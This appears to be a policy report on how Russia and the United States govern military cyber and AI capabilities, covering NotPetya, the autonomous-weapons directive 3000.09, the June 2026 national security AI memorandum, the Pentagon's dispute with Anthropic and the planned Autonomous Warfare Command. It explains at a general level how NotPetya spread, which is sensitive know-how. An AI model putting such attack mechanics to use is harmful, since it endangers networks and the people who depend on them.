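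The Russian intelligence agencies' hacking operations overlap. The US government holds the SVR responsible for the SolarWinds campaign, which reached its victims through a supplier's software. American indictments describe close relations between the FSB and criminal hackers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Cyber Units*. Congressional Research Service analysts also argue that Putin's personal style of rule makes the agencies compete for favour, coordinate poorly and duplicate one another's operations. The best-known case is the hacking of the US Democratic National Committee. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike found two Russian groups in the committee's network and saw no sign that they were working together. American officials later linked the groups to the SVR and the GRU.

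Rival agencies can check each other when they have a right to object. American agencies delayed Glowing Symphony in 2016 because the rules required Cyber Command to consult them. Russian services may have a similar procedure, but none is public, and a service that wants to impress the president gains little by raising doubts about its own plan.

### How NotPetya spread

On 27 June 2017, computers across Ukraine began to display a ransom demand. Hackers from the GRU had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, and hidden malware in its updates. Researchers called the malware NotPetya because it looked like an older ransomware program, Petya. It was meant to destroy data, and the attackers had no way to unlock the files even of victims who paid.

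Once NotPetya was on a computer, it could spread without further instructions. It used EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the NSA, to break into other machines through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had already issued a fix, but NotPetya also copied passwords from an infected computer's memory and used them to log in to other machines. A patched computer could still be infected if an administrator's password was stored on an unpatched computer on the same network.

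NotPetya searched connected networks rather than scanning the whole internet. That might have confined most of the damage to Ukraine, but many multinationals had not separated their Ukrainian offices' networks from the rest. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and the consumer goods maker Reckitt Benckiser had its production and shipping disrupted for up to two months. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine.

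News reports in early 2018 put NotPetya's cost to companies at more than $1.2 billion. According to CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*, American prosecutors counted over $1 billion in losses at a number of US organisations alone, and estimates of the worldwide total reach $10 billion. The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that a former official confirmed to a journalist, but the government has not published the calculation.

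The GRU could choose where to release NotPetya but had no known way to stop it afterward. WannaCry, which had spread using EternalBlue in May, checked a specific web address and stopped if it got a response, so a researcher halted most of it by registering the address. NotPetya had no such switch, and although researchers found that a file with a certain name protected a computer from it, someone had to put that file on each machine before the malware arrived.

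Stuxnet also spread beyond its target, but its makers had programmed it to sabotage only equipment set up like Iran's centrifuges, and it did little harm to most other computers it infected. NotPetya's makers limited where it started but put no comparable limit on what it destroyed. Six weeks earlier, WannaCry had used EternalBlue to spread quickly around the world, so the GRU had reason to expect NotPetya to spread too. Public evidence does not show whether its officers misjudged the danger or accepted it.

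### Who answered for it

Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the White House did so hours later, promising "international consequences". Russia denied responsibility. The European Union imposed sanctions on the GRU unit in July 2020, according to CERT-EU, its cybersecurity response team. That October an American grand jury charged six officers of the unit, known as Unit 74455 or Sandworm, over attacks between 2015 and 2019 (Fry and Rebo 2020, *Summary*). Fortune (2020) thought the charges were unlikely to bring anyone to justice.

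These measures came from foreign governments, and no Russian court, parliamentary committee or inspector is known to have examined the NotPetya operation. The public does not know who approved it or what that person understood about the risk. Russia is also bound by Article 36, but there is no public sign that a lawyer asked whether NotPetya was indiscriminate. Some of the most detailed argument over the attack took place in American courts, where insurers claimed that their policies' war exclusions released them from paying victims such as the drug maker Merck.

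The United States has not fully accounted for its own part either. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years before the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. The agency warned Microsoft once it knew of the theft, so a fix was available a month before publication. Within eleven weeks of publication, hackers whom Washington linked to North Korea used the tool for WannaCry and the GRU used it for NotPetya. The NSA has not publicly explained how it lost the tool, and nobody outside government knows who the Shadow Brokers were. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding when agencies should tell a software maker about a flaw and when they may keep it for their own use, but the decisions remain secret.

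## The United States: rules and offices for military AI

China and Russia disclose little about who must approve weapons that use AI. The United States has published its rules for reviewing autonomous weapons since 2012, and in June 2026 President Trump issued a broader public memorandum on AI in national security. American judges have also ruled on a dispute between the Pentagon and a company that tried to limit how the armed forces use its model. But executive branch officials wrote the main rules, apply them and can change them.

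### Which weapons need senior approval

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. The original version, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2012), included guidelines for a special review of certain weapons. The Pentagon reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, found that the new version revised the policy without radically changing it.

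DoD Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon has never set a fixed level, because it expects the appropriate level to vary with the weapon and the setting. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2025), a summary by a technology reseller, points out that the directive neither bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack.

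Whether a weapon needs senior review depends on what it does after someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one selects and attacks targets itself, even if an operator watches and can stop it. The directive exempts four groups from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects such as missiles
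- weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles on operations, under the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Breaking Defense that it made an armed robot dog easier to develop, because a gun that protects the robot by shooting at equipment no longer needs senior approval.

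The definitions therefore determine which weapons senior officials review. A missile still counts as semi-autonomous when an operator selects a group of targets, such as a formation of tanks, and the missile's software chooses which tank to hit. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need an update because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A programme office that wants to avoid a review has a reason to prefer the narrower reading of the term.

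### Two approvals, a legal check and a waiver

A weapon outside the exempt groups needs approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before the armed forces receive it.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design leaves room for human judgement, keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and limits the risk and harm of failures. A plan for realistic tests exists. Lawyers have done a preliminary review. |
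| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Tests in realistic conditions have shown that the weapon works as intended. Operators have training, procedures and controls they can understand. Lawyers have completed a full review. |

The 2023 version also created a working group to help these officials, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Kallenborn thought the group could be useful because the questions are technical and vary widely between weapons, but thought a lot would depend on its members. The approving officials all work in the Pentagon, and the directive gives no role to the State Department, which can at least comment on some cyber operations.

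The legal check covers the same questions as for any other weapon, including whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. Reviewing the design before development helps because engineers can still change it cheaply. Under the directive, the military must also retest a fielded system if machine learning alters its behavior, and an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its missions, targets or operating environment change substantially. The Tallinn Manual takes a similar approach to cyber tools.

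In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary may waive the senior review but not the legal one. A commander in a war could therefore receive an autonomous weapon that the policy and engineering chiefs had never examined, as long as a lawyer had approved it. This puts a heavy burden on the lawyers, because they depend on test results to judge whether a weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the senior review is when officials check whether those tests were realistic.

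Congress has added reporting duties. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Unlike the 48-hour rule for sensitive cyber operations, neither duty gives Congress prompt notice of a particular use. A Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

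Human Rights Watch called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of these weapons. Its criticism is strongest on the directive's lack of permanence, since a defense secretary can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. But the directive requires officials outside the programme that builds a weapon to examine it twice.

### What the directive does not cover

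The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities. If Cyber Command fields a program that chooses by itself which servers to disable, the three senior officials do not have to review it. Lawyers may still examine the program if a military department classes it as a weapon, and someone with delegated authority must approve the operation. Those checks date from a time when operators planned each step, so they do not require anyone to consider whether software should choose the target.

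Software that only recommends targets is also outside the directive, because it is not a weapon. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. That human decision, however brief, keeps such tools out of senior review. For the same reason, the directive probably would not have covered Israel's Lavender, even on the days when an officer spent 20 seconds on each name.

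### The update due in September 2026

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text remained the latest public rule. The Pentagon may have finished the update without releasing it, and the 30-day notice to Congress does not have to be public either.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told its clients in June that the update could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI. The memorandum calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A future secretary could regard the senior review as one of those barriers. The delay has become more awkward since October, when Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, for which his staff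 are already setting deadlines (Vincent, 2026).

### Memorandum 11

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration, NSM-25. It organises policy under four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff without delay.
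- Adaptation: they should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and build their own where commercial products are too insecure or too limited.
- Assurance: the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

The memorandum defines the terms in the assurance pillar. "Controllability", for instance, means being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. These definitions give testers something to measure, but the memorandum sets no minimum score and leaves testing methods to later documents.

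Commanders and heads of agencies answer for the lawful use of AI "at every level of command". This applies the familiar military principle that officers are responsible for what their subordinates do, and it prevents commanders from blaming the software. It works less well when the mistake comes from a choice no commander made, such as which data engineers used for training or a threshold that another office set. The memorandum creates no outside body to trace such errors. The reports it specifies go to the president's advisers, although it also orders a separate AI governance policy with its own reporting requirements.

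Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under this rule, an American supplier could not do to the Pentagon what Microsoft did to Unit 8200 in 2025. The rule makes military sense because people could die if a model stopped working during an operation. It also protects testing, because an unannounced change by the supplier could make earlier results worthless. But it prevents a supplier from stopping a use that it discovers to be unlawful.

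Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year but must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

### Three readings of the memorandum

Former officials who worked on AI policy and a privacy group reacted differently to the memorandum. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains companion essays written for the Council on Foreign Relations by Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

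Horowitz finds more continuity than change in the memorandum. Experts from both parties have long argued that people must remain responsible for military AI, and Biden's memorandum took the same position. He also thinks updating Directive 3000.09 makes sense and says officials already expected it. He doubts the people who will carry out the policy. In his view, the White House has spent eighteen months acting as if executive power had no constraints, and accountability through the chain of command works only if those at the top respect checks from outside it. He wants Congress to keep a close watch.

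Nguyen sees the memorandum as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on models that private companies built and that it cannot replicate. The government uses contracts, competition among suppliers and its own testing to gain some control. Under Biden, testing of frontier models was voluntary and went through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian standards body. Trump's memorandum brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of the contract. Nguyen approves of much of this but thinks it is still unsettled whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He thinks Congress should write the main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

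The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is far more critical. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accuses the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The Biden memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum safeguards. EPIC objects that the new memorandum provides nothing comparable. It also objects that the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens" overlook noncitizens in the United States, whom the Constitution also protects.

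EPIC is right about the text that Trump signed, but the memorandum also gave officials until early September to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems. That policy should match the rules for civilian agencies "as far as appropriate." The civilian rules set minimum safeguards for high-impact uses, so the new policy could restore part of what the old framework required, though the qualifier leaves officials free to restore very little.

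The three disagree more about how much a promise of lawful conduct is worth without outside enforcement than about the wording. Experience with cyber operations gives the sceptics some support. Canada's cyber authorisations included a promise to comply with international law before the departments had a clear way to test compliance. A general promise in an American memorandum could have the same weakness until officials write a procedure for checking particular systems against it.

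### From Project Maven to the Super Intelligence Office

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because analysts could not watch all the video that drones recorded, a problem much like Unit 8200's. The project used AI software to mark vehicles, people and other objects in the footage. Google worked on the project, but after employees protested, the company decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. That was an early sign that a supplier might object to military uses of its technology.

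In 2018 the Pentagon also created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the armed forces. It soon decided to combine the centre with its data and digital teams. A 2022 GAO report addressed recommendations to a Chief Digital and AI Officer "once established", and the Chief Digital and AI Office opened that year. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 gave this office, which also promotes AI, two oversight tasks: monitoring AI in autonomous weapons and helping to turn the Pentagon's ethical principles into requirements that engineers could test.

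Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir that combines intelligence and helps commanders follow and direct battles. Its use increased sharply in 2026, after Pentagon leaders ordered staff to make it a formal programme with its own place in the budget.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. The Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not mean the office has systems smarter than people, and it does not change existing law. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted.

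In late November the office's website listed only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, whereas earlier versions had named other officials. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven programme and that several other senior posts were vacant. Pentagon spokespeople declined to say who ran Maven and did not provide a current account of how the office is organised.

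Savan Kong, formerly the Pentagon's chief experience officer, accepts that every new team reorganises, but argues that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". A former military official warned that secrecy raises the risk that people will misuse AI. The Pentagon has not publicly explained the change. Security could justify withholding the names of junior staff, but it is a weak reason to withhold the name of a major programme's head when previous heads were publicly known. If the source is right, the vacancies matter more than the website, because nobody may be in charge of some decisions about Maven while more units are using it.

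Congress can still ask for the names in private, but the redesign makes oversight harder for the journalists and companies that often notice a problem first. Unit 8200's targeting software and Glowing Symphony both became public largely through such outside inquiry.

### What the auditors found

GAO is the nearest American equivalent of Canada's review agency for military AI, because it works for Congress and is outside the military chain of command. It audits programmes but does not examine individual strikes or judge whether they were lawful.

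In October 2026 GAO published a report on how closely the Pentagon's AI projects follow its guidelines for "responsible AI". The auditors surveyed projects including weapons for recognising targets and for detecting camouflaged ones. Officials said the projects do not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

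The admission carries some weight because it comes from officials who had little reason to exaggerate. It weakens the argument that internal rules are enough, though it does not mean that the weapons are unlawful or unsafe, since a team may neglect a documentation rule and still build a reliable product. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted the five principles behind the guidelines, one of which requires staff to understand how a system was developed and be able to trace its data. When a project ignores that principle, the lawyers and senior officials who later review the weapon have less to examine.

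GAO had earlier recommended that the Pentagon's AI strategy cover accountability more fully. It considered the matter settled after the Pentagon added GAO's accountability principles to its 2023 strategy and told its components to apply them. The October report shows that a strategy can reveal little about what project teams do.

Auditors also have more to cover each year. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, and urges them to collect lessons from past purchases. If the Pentagon buys models as fast as the June memorandum requires, GAO's reports will increasingly describe systems that their suppliers have already replaced.

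### AI at Cyber Command, and who writes the tests

In 2022 Congress ordered Cyber Command and the Pentagon's chief information officer to draw up a five-year plan for using AI in cyber operations. General Haugh later set up a task force for this work in the part of the command that hunts foreign hackers. The budget remained small until the command's request for fiscal year 2027, which rose from $5 million to $138 million, still under 4% of the money the command controls.

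The command's early work was mostly preparation. Operators collect data in many formats, and an AI tool cannot use them well until somebody labels them consistently, so the command planned to set common data standards and test tools in short pilots. AI could then shorten the preparation for each operation, letting the force meet more of the requests it now has to refuse. Approvals and legal reviews could become the bottleneck again, which would increase pressure to delegate them further.

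The June memorandum gives the NSA's director several tasks in governing AI beyond Cyber Command:

- help AI companies protect their most advanced models, including from rivals who copy a model by training on its answers, through the NSA's AI Security Center
- help plan secure computing centres and an AI test range
- help set up exchanges through which agencies can share data and models
- help write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with basic security practices for all national security agencies
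- submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, together with the Director of National Intelligence.

The memorandum set a deadline of early October for the test methods. General Rudd, the officer responsible for them, leads both the NSA and Cyber Command under the dual-hat arrangement, and Cyber Command wants to use AI quickly. The NSA is a reasonable choice for the job, since its staff know how attackers deceive and steal from computer systems, and few other agencies can run tests on secret networks. But Rudd has an interest in test methods that would let Cyber Command's tools pass without long delays.

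The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director must review the methods before publication, which provides a check by people who do not run operations. Both work for the White House, though, and the memorandum allows classified versions, so outside experts may never see how the government tests its most sensitive systems. A separate NSA director would have less personal stake in Cyber Command's results, but would still work closely with the command and share most of its priorities.

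The memorandum does not require anyone outside Cyber Command to test its tools, even if others write the testing methods. Outside testing could avoid the self-checking reported at Unit 8200.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but continued to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

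In January 2026 Hegseth directed officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, describes what followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

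The government ended a contract with Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Nguyen points out that the dispute involves two questions: who controls a system once the military has it, and what the military may do with it. The government has a strong case on control. Todd Blanche, writing as attorney general, argued that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but not a company's management, and a commander needs to know before a mission whether a tool will work.

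Anthropic's limits mattered because they covered things the government might lawfully do. Directive 3000.09 allows lethal autonomous weapons that pass review, so a contract for any lawful use would have let the Pentagon put Claude in one. Supporters of Anthropic's position can point out that the secretary may rewrite the directive, and that the Pentagon was about to revise it. Anthropic wanted a promise that would still hold if the directive changed.

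The litigation concerned the narrower question of whether the government may treat a supplier's refusal as a security threat. Anthropic argued that officials had punished it for its views in breach of the First Amendment, misused a security law and bypassed the normal process for cancelling contracts. Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief that it had to litigate in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two separate statutes. The courts reached opposite results.

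In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. In her order, she called the government's record "slim" and found no reasoned basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she called this "unlawful retaliation".

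In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, citing an active military conflict, but agreed to hear the case quickly. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). It also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

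Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law on supply chain risks does not cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly. Such enforcement also differs from sabotage in practice, because a buyer who knows a supplier's limits can plan around them or choose another product, but cannot plan around a hidden flaw. The majority would reply that a known restriction can still fail a soldier if people disagree during a mission about what it covers.

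Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision on the request by early December. Lin's ruling against the parallel designation was still in effect when the appeals court issued the ruling that Anthropic wants reheard.

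A final victory for Anthropic would remove the label but not restore the company's limits. The Pentagon could still decline to buy from a company that insists on them, and the June memorandum tells agencies to drop suppliers that repeatedly insist on such limits. Other companies will have noticed the consequences of Anthropic's refusal. Limits on lethal autonomy and domestic surveillance that a defense secretary cannot change alone would have to come from Congress, as Nguyen proposes.

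## The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command

The Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, would be a four-star headquarters for drones, robots and the software that runs them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 and wants it to start work by 1 October 2027. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. Like Cyber Command, it would hold service-like authorities, the powers over money, buying and training that normally belong to a military service. By early December 2026, Congress had not granted it any of these powers.

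### From a budget line to a four-star command

The plan first took shape in the budget. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon organisation, had received about $226 million before the administration asked Congress to give it roughly $54 billion for 2027, more than it requested for the whole Marine Corps. *Autonomy*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, puts the total request for drones and defences against them at nearly $74 billion.

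On 29 April Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare. A combatant commander can set up such a headquarters with the defense secretary's approval, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). Cyber Command began as a sub-unified command under Strategic Command. Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, announced its own autonomous warfare command in April.

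In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed "permitting the establishment" of a full combatant command, which its draft defence act calls the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command (RASCOM). Congressional officials told reporters that the committee had looked at Ukraine and Russia, which set up separate forces for unmanned systems in 2024 and 2025. The committee had also considered creating a new military service or leaving the work to the existing services and commands. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* quotes one official who called the debate "very long, very spirited and very useful".

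The Arms Control Association wrote that the committee wanted to mandate the command, but the draft provides only that the president "may" establish it. Senator Tim Kaine called the provision "permissive, not mandatory" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

Hegseth's September speech turned the option into a plan. He said the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also set up Project Agincourt, a team with a year to prepare the command. He named the team after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to technology companies, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth.

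On 30 November West and Strasiser sent senior officials and commanders a one-page memo with four deadlines:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- by 31 December 2026, discuss the command's buying and service-like powers with Congress
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, the point at which a unit can do a basic version of its job.

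The 2027 defence act had not passed when they wrote. Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reported that the House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill then, and its negotiators had been free to change or drop the Senate committee's proposal.

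### What the command would control

Hegseth has promised the command its own staff, budget and buying powers but has published few details. Section 917 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a Senate committee's June draft, gives the fullest description of what such a command might do. The committee wrote it before Hegseth announced his version, so the two may differ.

Under section 917, the commander would be responsible for training, doctrine, common technical standards and the supply of forces that operate robotic systems. These include unmanned aircraft, ships, submarines and ground vehicles, the AI that steers them, and defences against enemy drones. The draft excludes space systems, nuclear command networks, some missile defence and warning systems, and "autonomous cyber capabilities", which Directive 3000.09 already exempts from its senior review.

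The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each create a branch under the command, with its own careers and promotion tracks. RASCOM would pay for a smaller headquarters in each region, which would work under the local combatant commander. RASCOM's commander could not direct operations in another commander's area unless that commander handed over control or the defense secretary ordered it. Most of the time, the new command would prepare forces for others to use.

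The draft is more cautious about buying. The secretary could let the commander buy limited quantities of equipment for experiments, tests and first use, under contracts of up to $20 million each. The commander could also buy from catalogues in which a service has already agreed prices, and the draft sets no cap on those purchases. The command could therefore order large numbers of cheap drones but could not award a billion-dollar development contract.

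### Which powers need a new law

Sources disagree about whether the command itself needs a statute. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires one. Peters, in *It's Time To Restructure the U.S. Military's Command Plan*, written for the Heritage Foundation, argues that the president and the defense secretary are free to reissue the plan that assigns roles to the commands. Existing law supports Peters on this narrow point, since section 161 of the military code already lets the president establish combatant commands through the defense secretary, and section 917 relies on that authority. But a command created that way would start with an ordinary commander's powers and no special right to buy weapons or manage a budget.

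If Congress does not legislate, West and Strasiser wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The phrase refers to powers that the secretary already holds and can pass down by memo. Hegseth had shown how far this can go on 29 June, when he put most drone programmes under a single manager who reports to the deputy secretary. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) lists what he handed over without a new law. The manager can:

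- decide when a drone programme may move to its next stage
- set technical and safety standards for every system in the portfolio
- direct changes to the services' drone budgets, with disputes going to the deputy secretary
- oversee operational tests and decide when a system is ready for mass production
- stop the armed forces from fielding a system.

Under the memo, the manager does not control the largest weapons programmes, may move money only under existing rules, and has no authority over how commanders use their forces. A secretary cannot delegate control of money that Congress has not provided, and a later secretary could quickly cancel the arrangement.

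Delegation has an advantage for the Pentagon, though, because the limits in section 917 come with the powers it grants. If Congress fails to act, a command that Hegseth built by memo might be weaker and less permanent, but it would answer to Congress less, because the $20 million cap and the draft's yearly reports to Congress would not apply.

The memo's timetable makes this outcome more likely. The deadline for discussing the command's powers with Congress falls three weeks after the House committee released the final act. Any power missing from that text would probably have to wait for separate legislation or for the 2028 act. Congress usually finishes its defence acts near the end of the year, but Hegseth wants the command working by October.

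### The paths of two earlier commands

Two commands already have service-like authorities. Congress created Special Operations Command in 1986 over the objections of Pentagon leaders. Six years earlier, eight servicemen had died in a failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, and the rescuers had come from several services with little practice working together. Cyber Command grew more slowly and gained its powers one act at a time.

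| | Special Operations Command | Cyber Command | Autonomous Warfare Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| From start to full command | Full combatant command when it opened in 1987 | Eight years, 2010 to 2018 | One year planned, 2026 to 2027 |
| Source of its special powers | Statutes from 1986 onwards | Several acts from 2015 onwards | Section 917 if Congress enacts it, otherwise delegation |
| Conditions set by Congress | May buy only equipment specific to special operations | An early cap of $75 million a year on purchases; no separation from the NSA without certification | In section 917, a $20 million cap on some contracts, limits on directing forces, and yearly reports |
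| Civilian supervisor in law | An assistant secretary of defense | The Principal Cyber Advisor | None in section 917 |
| Main dependence | The services, for people and standard equipment | The NSA, for tools, networks and expertise | The services, for people and large weapons |

The Pentagon's timetable for AUTOWARCOM is closer to Special Operations Command's than to Cyber Command's, but Special Operations Command took over existing units, such as Army Rangers and Navy SEALs, whose members had trained for years. Even so, the Pentagon took several years to give it control of its own money. The services are only now creating careers for robot operators, so AUTOWARCOM would open before most of the specialists it needs have been trained, a weakness Cyber Command also had for more than a decade.

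AUTOWARCOM would have to negotiate with four services, the drone manager and the regional commanders, and no single officer could settle every dispute. Nobody is proposing a dual-hat, because the command would not depend on any one agency as Cyber Command depends on the NSA.

The regional arrangement in section 917 resembles that of Special Operations Command, which supplies people and specialised equipment while small headquarters in each region direct them under the local commander. The model suits special operations because few units do that work, but drones are spreading through the whole force, and an infantry squad's drone may soon be as ordinary as its radio. Congress could limit Special Operations Command to equipment that only its own forces need, but drawing such a line for drones would be hard.

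### Start-up money in doubt

The administration asked for most of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's money through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, outside the yearly spending acts. By June, senators who write the spending acts were casting doubt on another reconciliation bill for defence (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In mid-October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion through reconciliation (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Later that month, Myers (2026) found that the money to start the command depended on a bill that might not pass (*Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

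The senators do want to pay for drones. Their spending bill moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into regular yearly funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that progress on drones, munitions and other priorities needs steady increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve it. Such funding could buy drones for the services without paying for a new headquarters.

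Full funding would also create a problem, because the $54 billion request is more than thirteen times the budget that Cyber Command controls after sixteen years. Cyber Command had to build up its acquisition staff before Congress trusted it with its current budget. Nobody has announced how much of the money AUTOWARCOM would manage, but even half would give it more than six times Cyber Command's budget in its first year.

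Former defence officials told The Intercept that the plans were ripe for waste, fraud and abuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They also criticised Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Hegseth announced in the same speech. Its leaders include Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons. The study does not award contracts, but its conclusions could influence what the new command buys.

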